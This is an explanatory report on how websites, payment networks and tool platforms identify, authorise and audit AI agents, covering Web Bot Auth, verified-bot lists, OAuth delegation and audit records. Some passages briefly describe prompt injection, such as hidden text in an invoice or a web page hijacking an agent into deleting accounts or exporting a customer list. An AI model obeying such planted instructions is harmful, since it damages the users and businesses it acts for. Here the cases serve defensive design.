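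An operator can prevent this by adding a hash of the data to the request and signing the hash too. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic consists of GET requests, and because requiring it would force agents to hold all their data in memory before sending any. That seems reasonable for a search crawler, but a regulator would have good reason to require the hash for agents that spend money.

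The nonce offers another defence, because a site that remembers every nonce until the signature expires can reject a second request with the same one. This takes a lot of resources for a company with servers around the world, because all the servers would need to share one list. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not run this check and instead advises operators to let signatures expire after about a minute. The ChatGPT request's signature lasted an hour, much longer than Cloudflare advises.

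### Requests without a signature

Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major insist that a website can infer nothing from a missing signature, because the sender may be a person, an old program or an agent, and may or may not be trying to hide. Their draft neither requires websites to treat unsigned requests differently nor gives them grounds to do so.

A website can ask for a signature by rejecting a request with an error message that specifies the signature it wants. An agent that can sign can then try again. An ordinary browser has no key to sign with, so asking for a signature is practical only on pages meant for agents or with visitors that have already declared themselves to be agents.

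Even a declared agent may have a legitimate reason not to sign its requests. Google, for example, calls its use of the protocol experimental and signs only some of its agent's requests, so an unsigned request under that agent's name could be genuine or fake. Google tells websites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement.

A law requiring services to reject every agent without a valid signature would need to allow for such cases and for outages. If an operator's directory failed, websites whose stored copies had expired could no longer check the operator's signatures, and all its law-abiding customers might lose access at once.

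### What the charter leaves out

The working group's charter covers websites that primarily serve people and excludes programming interfaces. It therefore doesn't cover the workshop's payment through the bank's interface, where a rule about agents that spend money would matter most. The cryptography would still let a bank check the same kind of signature, and payment networks have already built on it. But a financial regulator couldn't cite the group's future standard as the accepted way to identify agents at banks. It would have to write its own requirements or rely on access tokens, which may identify the account but not the agent.

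Traffic between agents is also outside the charter. In the scam-call example from *IDs for AI Systems*, the police followed links from sub-agents with different operators back to the agent that created them. Web Bot Auth doesn't provide such links. A request can carry more than one signature. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent fetches a page through another company's remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The page's owner can see that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. An investigator would have to establish that from the companies' own records. The charter also excludes protocols other than HTTP, so it wouldn't apply to the telephone call itself.

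The group will not authenticate the end user either, so a shop owed money for 4,000 hinges would still depend on the hosting company's records to identify the user. A regulator could require the company to keep and share those records, but the regulator would first have to identify the company and have some power over it.

Others have begun to work on this gap. Rijo reported in November 2026 that a new coalition was taking agent identity to the IETF, but did not name its members. At that month's IETF meeting, participants in an exploratory session called AUDIT discussed how to trace what agents do on behalf of others. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to debate the scope of a possible working group, so any standard is probably a long way off.

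Better tracing would reduce privacy. Flanagan worries that services could combine their records of a person's agents and learn much more than they could from ordinary browsing. An instruction to an agent might reveal that its user has a medical condition, or is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Flanagan also points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

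The charter also excludes a common vocabulary for stating a bot's purpose. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI crawlers to disclose both their identity and their purpose, and a signature could help only with identity. OpenAI's directory in Castle's example listed the purpose only as "ai". A publisher could not tell from that whether the visitor was collecting text to train a model or looking up an answer for one reader. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), proposes a standard format for operators to describe their bots. Operators would write these descriptions themselves, so somebody would still have to check them.

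The group also leaves reputation to others. Websites cannot use the protocol to warn each other about an agent. If the hinge shop bars an address after sixty cancelled orders, a competitor will have to discover the problem itself. A regulator could collect complaints from many shops and publish the addresses involved, or leave this to private companies that already see traffic to many websites.

The group will not work on ways to distinguish people from bots that don't take part, which is the most serious omission for enforcement. A legislature could fill most of the other gaps by imposing more duties, for example by requiring operators to sign the data in an order or keep records of their customers. It could also make signing compulsory, but the shop would still have only the older signals for recognizing an unsigned request from an agent.

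## Cloudflare's and the payment networks' lists of trusted agents

The hinge shop's software can check a signature automatically, but its owner has no time to investigate every unfamiliar company that signs a request. Most shops will probably rely on someone else's list of operators to admit. Cloudflare keeps one, and Visa and Mastercard have started lists for agents that buy things.

### Getting onto Cloudflare's list, and off it

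Cloudflare has published a directory of "verified bots" since 2022. A typical entry is a search crawler, which does one job for the company that runs it. In August 2025, Cloudflare added a second category, "signed agents" (Lee, *The age of agents*). These agents take instructions from many users, and the platform they run on signs their requests with Web Bot Auth. The first four were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the company Block), and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

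Cloudflare now admits agents to the verified list itself. Its current policy, *Verified bots*, sets two conditions. An operator must identify its bot reliably, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of internet addresses with a stable user-agent string, or a lookup that turns an address back into a domain name. The bot must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable and have no record of attacking websites or evading their owners' preferences. A signature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to get a bot onto the list.

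To apply with a signature, an operator gives Cloudflare the address of its key directory. In its guide to the IETF drafts, Cloudflare tells operators to sign the directory too, which the newest draft, from August 2026, leaves optional. Cloudflare also still rejects the labelled form of the Signature-Agent header that this draft requires, so an operator that follows the draft exactly will fail Cloudflare's check.

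Cloudflare removes an operator from its list if an attacker takes over the operator's addresses, if the operator leaves security holes unpatched, or if its traffic doesn't match the purpose it disclosed. These conditions are a little like those of a licence, but neither admission nor removal depends on whether anyone has tested the AI model behind the agent. Cloudflare assures the shop that the operator has identified itself honestly and behaved acceptably so far.

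### What a site owner can allow or block

Cloudflare's standard settings let every verified bot through until *Your site, your rules* changed them on 1 July 2026. Verification now only makes a bot eligible for admission, and the site's setting for that type of bot determines whether it gets in. Cloudflare sorts bots into eleven types by what they do and lets all its customers, including non-paying ones, set a rule for three of them: Search, Agent and Training. "Agent" covers software that acts for a person, usually while the person waits. Checkout is a separate type, "Transact", so the workshop's agent might count as one type while it looks for hinges and as another when it pays.

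New defaults took effect on 15 September for sites that join Cloudflare, as Cloudflare's *Bots Changelog* (2026) had announced.

| Type of traffic | Default for a new site |
|---|---|
| Verified, Search | Allowed |
| Verified, Agent | Blocked on pages that display advertisements |
| Verified, Training | Blocked on pages that display advertisements |
| Not verified | Blocked |

An owner can instead allow agents everywhere or block them everywhere. On 21 August, Cloudflare revised its rules for training crawlers but did not change these options for agents, according to PPC Land's *cloudflare blocks opaque ai crawlers from sites that disallow training*.

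The hinge shop carries no advertising, so under these defaults it would admit the workshop's agent. A trade magazine that reviews hinges and depends on advertising would refuse the same agent, however well the agent identified itself. This refusal protects the magazine's income and doesn't depend on whether the agent is safe.

It also weakens the reason to sign. Signing earns operators more access, as Cloudflare says honesty will, if Cloudflare would otherwise recognise their unverified bots and block them on every page. But an agent that passes for a person using Chrome can read the magazine, while an agent that signs its requests can't. Signing also reveals that an agent is automated. Lee reports that signed requests from Cloudflare's own remote-browser service, Browser Rendering, always receive a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that is certainly automated. On pages with advertisements,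 then, signing is worthwhile only if Cloudflare catches most of the agents that don't sign.

### The host's name or the builder's

Suppose the freelance programmer runs the workshop's agent on Browserbase, which rents out browsers on its own machines. When one of those machines opens the shop's website, Browserbase signs the request. The signature shows that Browserbase runs the browser, but the shop learns nothing about the programmer or the workshop. Another Browserbase customer who buys up concert tickets to resell them would be identified to the shop in the same way. Browserbase compares the signature to a passport that the agent presents on arrival, which is misleading because a passport shows who the traveller is.

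Amazon's agent-hosting service also signs only as the host, but Google signs for an agent it makes itself, so Google's signature identifies the builder.

A builder can get its own entry on the list. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, a tool that inspects web pages, runs on Browser Rendering but signs with a different key. In 2025 Cloudflare classed the scanner as a verified bot because one team directs everything it does. Cloudflare refused Browser Rendering that status because anyone who rents it can direct it. The programmer could copy this arrangement by publishing a key and applying to Cloudflare. He would have to look after the key, and Browserbase would have to let him sign with it. The arrangement is much easier for Cloudflare, which owns both the tool and the browser.

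The current policy lists both kinds of service as verified, but labels a service "direct" if only its operator can send requests under that name and "intermediary" if many end users can. Cloudflare calls the resulting problem "transitive trust": a site may trust the payments company Stripe without trusting everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a hobby project.

Cloudflare's experimental remedy is an extra line in the request, the Forwarded header, in which the intermediary names the party behind it. Its example contains only the name "openai". The shop could use this line to admit the programmer's agent and refuse the ticket reseller's. However, the name comes with no key of its own, so the shop would have to trust Browserbase to have checked its customer. Browserbase would also need to sign the line, because otherwise anyone relaying the request could change the name. Cloudflare doesn't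 list the line among the parts that a signature must cover.

This matters for any rule aimed at builders. If a law required builders to test agents before letting them spend money, the shop couldn't apply it to a request that identifies only Browserbase. Browserbase could, since it knows its customers' accounts and can close them. It also has a reason to police them, because it could lose its trusted status with Cloudflare, which says that more than 20% of web domains sit behind its network and calls such a loss "a deterrent with teeth". A host that fears removal may police its builders more closely than a distant regulator could, although one careless builder might cause all the host's other customers to lose access.

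Browserbase does not rely on signatures alone, and concedes that the usefulness of its passport depends on how many partners accept it. According to Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity*, it also works with Fingerprint, which recognises its agents from hundreds of browser, device and network signals, and with the password manager 1Password, which connects agents to their users' credentials. The password may be the most informative of these for the hinge shop, because if the agent logs in to the workshop's account, the shop knows which customer it is dealing with, whoever hosts the browser.

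### Shopping with a registered agent

Visa and Mastercard attach an agent's identity at a different point. On 14 October, Cloudflare (2025) announced that merchants could use Web Bot Auth to recognise agents under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that scheme and Mastercard's similar Agent Pay. Lohe and Allen wrote on behalf of Cloudflare, which helped Visa and Mastercard build the two schemes.

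An agent's developer first registers it with the payment network. Visa and Mastercard each run a directory where they publish the public keys of the agents registered with them.

If the programmer has registered the workshop's agent with Visa, the agent signs its request when it opens the shop's hinge catalogue. The signature includes a tag, "agent-browser-auth", which means the agent is only browsing. Cloudflare checks this signature for the shop as it would any other, except that it takes the key from Visa's directory and also checks the tag and the nonce, a random value that should appear only once.

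When the agent is ready to buy, it sends another signed request with the tag "agent-payer-auth". The shop can therefore set different rules for browsing and paying, for example by letting any registered agent see the catalogue but limiting the size of an order. The shop can also indicate whether it expects payment through a network token (a substitute for the card number), the guest checkout page that people use, or a micropayment. The payment network can link the transaction to a cardholder, in this case the workshop.

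In ordinary Web Bot Auth, the nonce is optional and Cloudflare doesn't look for repeats. For payments, the nonce is compulsory, and Lohe and Allen write that Cloudflare remembers recent ones and rejects a copied request. So the dishonest employee who copied the headers from an order for 40 hinges should fail if he attached them to a second order. But their sample signature covers only the shop's name and the page's path, so Cloudflare could not use it to detect that somebody had changed the quantity in the original order. The sample also carries the ordinary Web Bot Auth tag, so it would fail the tag check they describe a few lines later.

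### What registration adds to a signature

Anyone can buy a domain name and publish a key there, but only Visa can put a key in Visa's directory. The shop therefore has a known company to complain to when a registered agent misbehaves. If Visa removes the agent's key, every shop that relies on the directory will stop accepting it once stored copies expire. The freelance programmer would then have to register again with a company that already knows him, whereas under Web Bot Auth alone he could get back in by buying a new domain name for a few euros.

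The link to a card is at least as valuable, because it makes orders much easier to trace than Cloudflare's own list does. When the agent orders 4,000 hinges, a Web Bot Auth signature leads the shop only to a host, which might not disclose its customer. A card payment is tied to a cardholder and a bank, and there is an established procedure for disputing the charge.

A list of trusted agents may not settle who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Lohe and Allen don't explain how the payment networks vet developers before registering them, or who pays when an agent misunderstands its user. The checks establish which agent is making a request and whether it is there to buy something, and a hijacked agent would pass all of them.

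Registration could also give agents more access than it should. Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would let all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a site's other bot protection and firewall rules. This would be convenient for a shop that wants sales from agents and distrusts other automated traffic, but it would also make a registered agent's private key very attractive to thieves.

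Neither scheme covers all of the workshop's business, because a transfer through the bank's programming interface involves no card and the bookkeeping tool sells nothing to the agent. Merchants can also refuse registered agents. When the schemes appeared, Amazon and Shopify together controlled more than half of American online retail and were blocking AI agents, according to PPC Land's *cloudflare partners with visa and mastercard to secure ai agent shopping*. They wanted to keep control of how customers discover products and to protect their advertising businesses.

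### Cloudflare's proposals of November 2026

Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms*, published on 4 November 2026, introduced tools that let a site be more selective about shared agents. The next day, the company published Bryan Becker's position paper on the 14 problems that agents cause.

Both announcements concern what Cloudflare calls personal agents, which take instructions from a person and control a browser or computer in the cloud. Cloudflare's examples are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a summary of the first announcement, describes a display that lists the agents visiting a site and counts each one's requests. The site's owner can allow each supported agent, block it only on pages with advertisements, or block it entirely.

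The Hashed User ID identifies a customer's account. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) had explained a month earlier that the company generates the ID on its own servers. A site that uses Cloudflare's account-abuse product can now see whether a personal agent submitted a login or a registration, and which agents have acted for the account before. If an unfamiliar agent logs in to the workshop's account and begins placing and cancelling orders, the shop can write a firewall rule against that account's Hashed User ID without blocking other customers who use the same agent.

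Because Cloudflare creates the label, the agent's operator doesn't have to cooperate, and the rule should work even against an agent that never signs a request. This is an advantage over the lists. But the label belongs to an account, so it presumably can't help with visitors who browse without logging in or who pay through a guest checkout. The abuser can also open another account. The label adds no information about the person behind the account, so the shop has to rely on whatever name and address the customer gave when registering.

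The central rule of Becker's paper, the "Intermediation Principle", is that the relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's duties to keep that relationship secure, should survive when an agent comes between them. The hinge shop should be able to recognise the workshop as a regular customer, serve it accordingly and hold it responsible for unpaid bills, as if the office manager had visited the website herself. The agent's operator should be accountable too, since an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

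That seems a fair principle for orders and unpaid bills, but it is less clear what the principle requires when somebody is only browsing. The office manager can read the shop's catalogue today without giving her name, and if the principle preserves the old relationship, it should preserve that freedom too. The paper includes a four-level scale of user identity, which at least allows for sites that need to know very little. Cloudflare's verified list is about operators rather than users, so a site could use both.

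For now this is mostly a plan. AiSeek reports that Cloudflare still regards passing on information about the user as a future goal, which depends on methods for protecting privacy, judging reputation and assigning responsibility. Rijo reports that the coalition taking this work to the IETF is called Trusted Agent Delegation. Its members were still unnamed on 8 November, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it included the companies that run personal agents, whose cooperation the plan needs.

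### Agents on the user's own device

Becker deals separately with agents that run on a person's own machine, such as OpenClaw. If the office manager installed one on her laptop, the shop might not notice that software was doing the shopping.

A list of trusted hosts doesn't help here because there is no host. The software's maker could put a private key in every copy, but somebody would soon extract it and sign other programs' requests with it. If each user generated a key instead, the list would need an entry for every user, and the keys would identify individual people, which Meunier and Major's draft forbids.

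Block designed its agent Goose to run locally, according to a Block engineer quoted in Lee's announcement, yet Lee groups it with agents that use remote browsers. Goose is open source, so anyone can change it and run the altered version. Putting "Goose" on a list of trusted agents therefore can't guarantee that every copy is trustworthy, and Lee doesn't explain in the announcement who would hold the signing key for those copies.

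### A few companies at the gate

The website Agent Community objects that Cloudflare's programme is centralised and curated. Operators have to apply, satisfy a policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and they drop off the list when their traffic goes quiet. Agent Community accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers but considers it gatekeeping for the web as a whole. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* set the minimum at more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, which a freelance programmer with a handful of small clients might never reach.

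When Cloudflare declines an application, its dashboard shows the decision but not the reason. The operator has to ask customer support why.

Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest, even if it never exploits it. It competes with some of the companies it judges, since it rents out browsers, as Browserbase and Anchor Browser do. In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that will give agents a way to pay and a verifiable identity. That identity is optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). If websites come to expect it, operators may have to buy from the company that also decides whether they are trustworthy.

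Cloudflare's main reply is that website owners decide. They can change the defaults, and a site that wants to check signatures itself can ask to have Cloudflare's verification switched off. Anyone, customer or not, can look up the listed bots in a public directory. In July, Cloudflare also promised to make the process for getting verified more open and transparent. Its two current conditions for verification do not mention traffic volume, which suggests that the promise had some effect.

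The reply is only partly convincing. Defaults matter a great deal when millions of small sites have nobody to adjust them. Sites that pay more also get finer control. Cloudflare (2026) gives free customers the newer AI settings and a single switch against bots in general, while its most expensive plan allows separate rules for particular pages and individual bots. Cloudflare concedes that trust passed along a chain of companies may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggests that small sources of traffic will need more private methods.

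Under its charter, the IETF working group leaves reputation to others, so the future standard will not make Cloudflare or Visa the official judge of who is trustworthy, and anyone may start a rival list. But critics may be disappointed that the charter does nothing to stop a private list from becoming indispensable. The group's guidance on openness is also overdue.

Payment networks raise a narrower version of the same concern. Shops can already choose which cards to accept, and banks and merchants are used to the networks' rules. But many shops could turn away an agent whose developer fails to register with Visa or Mastercard before the agent can even look up a price, because both schemes cover browsing as well as paying.

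The concentration that worries critics would be useful to a regulator. By ordering Cloudflare to remove an operator from its list, a regulator could affect that operator's access to a fifth of web domains without having to find and persuade the domains' owners. A government might achieve the same result through an informal request, with no court involved. An operator that reapplied might see only the word "Rejected" on its dashboard.

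## Access tokens and delegation records at tool platforms

The bank and the bookkeeping tool, unlike the hinge shop, require a login or a key, so every request they accept belongs to an account. They may still not know whether the account's owner or her agent sent the request, or who built the agent.

### How an agent gets a token

Many platforms give programs access through OAuth, a family of standards that let a program use a person's account on another service. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) notes that OAuth is nearly two decades old and handles everyday cases, such as an app that reads someone's calendar without learning the password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends OAuth for agents too. This July 2026 draft is an individual proposal to the IETF, and its six authors work for companies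 that include OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, which sells login systems.

Suppose the workshop wants its agent to enter invoices. The agent sends the office manager to the bookkeeping company's login page, where she logs in without revealing her password to the agent. She sees what the agent is asking to do and approves it. The company's authorisation server, the program that grants access, then sends the agent a code through her browser. The agent proves its identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

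The agent may reach the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 and which is now the usual way to connect AI models to tools. An MCP server offers a list of functions, such as "create invoice", with descriptions that a model can read. The model picks one, the agent's software sends the request, and the server carries it out. MCP has no identity system of its own. It relies on OAuth for servers that agents reach over the internet, but the 2025 versions of its specification made OAuth optional for these servers.

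With OAuth, the bookkeeping tool can refuse a token that has expired, belongs to another service or doesn't cover the requested action. If the manager approved only the entry of invoices, a request to delete last year's accounts fails, even when hidden text in an invoice has hijacked the agent. The tool can also cancel the agent's token without affecting the manager's login. A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't give the hinge shop these controls, because it doesn't show what the user allowed.

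### Whose name goes in the log

Some agents don't have their own token. The manager might paste her personal key into the agent's settings, or the agent might use a browser session where she is already logged in. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes how a web page could trick such an agent into exporting a company's customer list at 2 a.m., while the log would show an employee with the right access running an ordinary export. Security specialists call this impersonation, since the agent appears to the service as the user. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent.

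Darinor slightly overstates how universal the problem is. In the token format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the "client_id" field identifies the program and the "sub" (for "subject") field identifies the user. If the agent in the example had obtained its token under its own client_id, the customer database could have recorded both, and an incomplete log would be the database owner's fault. But when an agent uses a person's key or session, there is only the person's identity to record.

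If a false invoice appears under the workshop manager's name alone, she can't easily show that she didn't enter it, and the bookkeeping company can't bar the agent without locking her out as well.

### One token exchange, step by step

OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published in January 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another. Suppose the workshop's agent has a token from the manager's login and now needs one for the bookkeeping tool. It sends the authorisation server two tokens. The "subject token" represents the manager, and the "actor token" proves which agent is asking. The agent also states which service it wants to use and for what. The server checks both tokens, decides whether this agent may act for this user, and issues a new token with contents like these:

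```
{
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "aud": "bookkeeping-tool",
  "scope": "invoices.create"
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (for "actor") identifies the agent. The "aud" (for "audience") field identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" gives the permission. A real token would also have an expiry time and the server's signature. With this token, the bookkeeping tool can log that the purchasing agent created an invoice on the office manager's behalf.

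The actor token is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the server may issue a token that contains only the manager's identity, and the log will look as if she did the work herself. The standard therefore supports both impersonation and delegation, and whoever runs the authorisation server chooses between them. In Darinor's view, most agent software still impersonates its users.

Now suppose the purchasing agent creates a sub-agent to read scanned invoices. The sub-agent makes an exchange of its own, using the purchasing agent's token as the subject token, and the "act" field grows:

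```
"act": {
  "sub": "invoice-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and earlier actors are nested inside it, so an investigator can read the chain back to the manager. But under RFC 8693, earlier actors are information only, and services are to base their decision on the current actor and the token's other main fields. If the bookkeeping tool has blocked the purchasing agent, a sub-agent with a new name could still get in, unless the authorisation server refuses the token exchange.

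### Credentials for the agent itself

All this depends on the agent being able to prove its identity. Kasselman and colleagues propose giving every agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity lasts, and a cryptographic key to prove that the identifier belongs to it. The credentials should expire quickly and renew automatically, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

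They call static API keys, the long-lasting passwords that many programs use today, an "antipattern". Anyone who copies such a key can use it, the key doesn't show who is using it, and replacing it is difficult.

The AI model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker's hidden instructions could cause it to reveal them. The software around the model should attach the token to requests instead. A hijacked model can still make that software send a harmful request, so the token's permissions need to be narrow as well.

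Many agents ask their user to click "OK" before a sensitive step. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept this click alone as authorisation. They say the authorisation server should obtain the approval, for example through a notification on the user's phone. If the workshop's agent tried to pay for 4,000 hinges, the bank would ask the office manager directly, so the agent could not answer for her. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for such notifications isn't well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

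Another recommendation is that a tool that calls another tool shouldn't pass on the token it received from the agent, since every program that handles the token is another place it could be stolen from. It should exchange the token for a new one meant for the next service. Within a large platform, the programs that process a request can use a "transaction token", which fixes details such as the amount of a payment, so a thief who found one in a log file couldn't reuse it for a larger sum.

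Platforms would also have to keep tamper-evident logs of their authorisation decisions. They could subscribe to warnings from other services, and would have to stop honouring a permission without undue delay once they learned it had been withdrawn. Web Bot Auth offers operators no channel for such warnings. If the workshop's login provider noticed that somebody had taken over the agent, it could alert the bank and the bookkeeping tool at the same time, if both had subscribed.

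Regulators may be most interested in the checks made before an agent receives its credentials. The system that issues them can check the agent's software, where it came from and what machine it runs on, and could in principle withhold credentials from an agent that nobody has tested. But the draft doesn't require any particular check, and the agent's operator may well run the issuing system, so a bank would have to decide whether to trust credentials issued this way.

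### Records of what sub-agents do

A token's chain of actors shows who passed authority to whom, but not what the user originally asked for. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

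Their first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), appeared in May. The September version still focuses mainly on AI agents but extends the design to other complex software. It proposes four types of record.

| Record | Contents | Example from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, answers and approvals | The manager asks for forty hinges for no more than €300 |
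| Action | A request at the point where it took effect | The bookkeeping tool creates an invoice |
| Delegation | Who gave which authority to whom, and its limits | The purchasing agent lets a sub-agent read invoices for half an hour |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The manager raises the limit to €400 |

All the records from one task share a trace identifier, and each can link to the event that led to it. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the delegation record contains both agents' identities, the permission granted and its expiry time. In the draft's example, an agent called agent-42 gives agent-sub-1 permission to send email from 10:01 until 10:30. If the sub-agent delegates further, the chain of participants gets longer, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier ones.

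The samples, which share a trace identifier, also illustrate what an auditor might look for. Agent-42 creates a calendar entry at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve changes to the calendar until 10:02. At 10:01, the agent passes on permission to send email, although its own recorded permission covers only the calendar. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer the samples as illustrations and presumably didn't mean to depict a breach, but in a real case an auditor would want to know where the agent got those permissions.

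A sample token in the same draft puts the agent in the "sub" field, whereas the main text reserves that field for the user when the user is a person. The field names are placeholders, but companies would have to agree on such details before combining their records. Otherwise, the same field might identify the user in one company's records and the agent in another's.

Services record each request as they received it, so the design doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. An independent log can also issue receipts that make later denial difficult. The design would still fail if a hostile service refused to keep records or if all the operators colluded. The September version also lets each agent keep its own records, which requires more trust in its operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend the records for investigations after the event and don't cover live enforcement. Because linked records would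 expose more of what users do, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers or using a different one for each service.

Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked what happens when one step in a chain uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. This could easily happen to the workshop. If its invoice-reading service logs in to the bookkeeping tool with an old API key, the tool receives no token listing the earlier actors.

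### The AUDIT session

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. It lists six existing groups with overlapping work, including those for OAuth and Web Bot Auth. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

The session went ahead at the November meeting in San Francisco with a narrower agenda. The IETF scheduled talks on three uses: by consumers, by companies that set up cloud systems, and for auditing audio and text. Flanagan mentions the session in her account of the meeting, but it is unclear whether participants supported a working group. Even if they did, the IETF's leadership would have to approve a charter before the group could start writing a standard.

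### When a platform forbids delegation

A platform that finds long chains of agents hard to follow could forbid them, for instance by refusing to issue tokens to sub-agents. Alan Karp, who has worked on delegation for decades, argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (2026) that this makes systems less secure. He wrote the article for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group.

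Suppose someone has permission to read and change a database, and wants to look something up with a program she doesn't fully trust. The safe course is to give the program read-only permission. If the platform doesn't let her pass on any of her permissions, she may give the program her own credential instead. The program can then change the database in her name, and the log no longer shows which of them did what. Even if the platform prevents her from sharing the credential, she can relay the program's requests through her own session.

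Limits on the length of a delegation chain have a similar flaw, because the platform has to guess how its customers organise their work. A three-step limit that suits a customer today might fail once the customer adds a security check that countersigns each request. Karp would replace the ban with a policy such as "Please do not delegate", ask people who break it why they did, and use the logs to improve the policy.

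The point about relaying is hard to answer because a purchasing agent can always carry out a hidden sub-agent's instructions itself, and the bookkeeping tool will detect only the purchasing agent. A regulator that banned sub-agents might therefore lose the records of them without getting rid of them.

Karp is less persuasive in expecting most people to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their job. That may be true of employees and business partners, but a fraudster or a hijacked agent won't give an honest reason for an exception. A bank's cap on payments, by contrast, works even if the bank never learns that a sub-agent exists.

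### NIST's project and design tenets

On 5 February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). The standards under consideration include OAuth and MCP. NIST asked companies how they might identify an agent, what information should accompany its identity, and how agents differ from other software.

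In January, NIST had separately requested information about securing AI agent systems. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, replied in March that agent systems need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. This fits the history of token exchange, which had been available for six years by then.

In August, NIST began a series of blog posts based on the public comments on its February proposal. The first discussed current practices that make agents insecure and noted that identity systems had faced many of the same problems for decades. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October. Its tenets concern the organisations that issue credentials as much as the platforms that check them. The posts are not binding, but contracts and security reviews often incorporate NIST's advice.

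The project's scope is a greater limitation for enforcement. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to identify or manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. The project could help the workshop keep track of its own agent, but the bookkeeping company needs help with agents built by strangers.

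### From an account to a builder

The manager's account identifies the workshop, but not the freelance programmer who built the agent. OAuth can identify him too, because a program's developer traditionally registers it with the platform and receives a client_id. If the programmer did this, the bookkeeping company has his details and can cancel the client_id, which would cut off his agent for all his customers at once. If a law required builders to test their agents, the company could enforce it by asking for the test certificate once, at registration, instead of checking every request.

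How much the company learns about developers depends on how it registers them. If they sign themselves up, it may have only an email address. Kasselman and colleagues also describe two methods that need no earlier contact between the parties. A program can register itself, or its client_id can be a web address where the builder has published a description of it. These methods suit agents that discover new tools as they work, but they also let a barred builder return under another address, as an operator can with Web Bot Auth.

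It can also be unclear whether a client_id refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that participants in a joint session at the November IETF meeting discussed how loosely OAuth has drawn this distinction. If the programmer's twelve customers all use copies with the same client_id, the bookkeeping tool can distinguish the customers by their accounts, but it can't distinguish two copies used by the same customer. Cancelling the client_id because of one faulty copy cuts off all twelve customers.

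Shared keys also make the records less clear. Suppose the programmer opens one account with the invoice-reading service and uses its API key in all twelve agents. The service can trace a forged invoice to him, but not to the customer whose agent sent it. If the workshop opens the account and gives him the key, the service's records name the workshop but not him. The key identifies whoever signed up, who may be neither the person using the agent nor the one who built it.

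An investigator would also have to combine several companies' logs. The agent may appear as "purchasing-agent" in the bookkeeping tool's logs, under a client_id in the bank's, and only under a key in the invoice-reading service's. Each company decides how long to keep its logs, and some may require a court order before sharing them. Chan and colleagues' agent identifiers would give the companies a common label, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's trace identifier would connect the steps of a single task, but both are still proposals. For now, the investigator would have to match the entries by time, amount and invoice number.

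## Anonymous credentials as an alternative to named agents

A common label would save the investigator that work, but it would be just as useful to anyone who wanted to profile the workshop. Anonymous credentials avoid the label by letting an agent prove that it belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is. A service can then admit or refuse the agent but can't follow it from visit to visit.

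### What linked visits reveal

Suppose in one week the workshop's agent asks the hinge shop for sixty days to pay, looks up a lender's rates, checks the second-hand price of a bandsaw and reads a page about redundancy pay. Each visit is unremarkable on its own, but together they suggest that the workshop is running out of money. A supplier who knew this might demand payment in advance.

Flanagan warns that the instructions an agent passes on could reveal even more, such as the most its user would pay for a flight. But Flanagan accepts that identifying agents would help settle who pays when an agent overspends.

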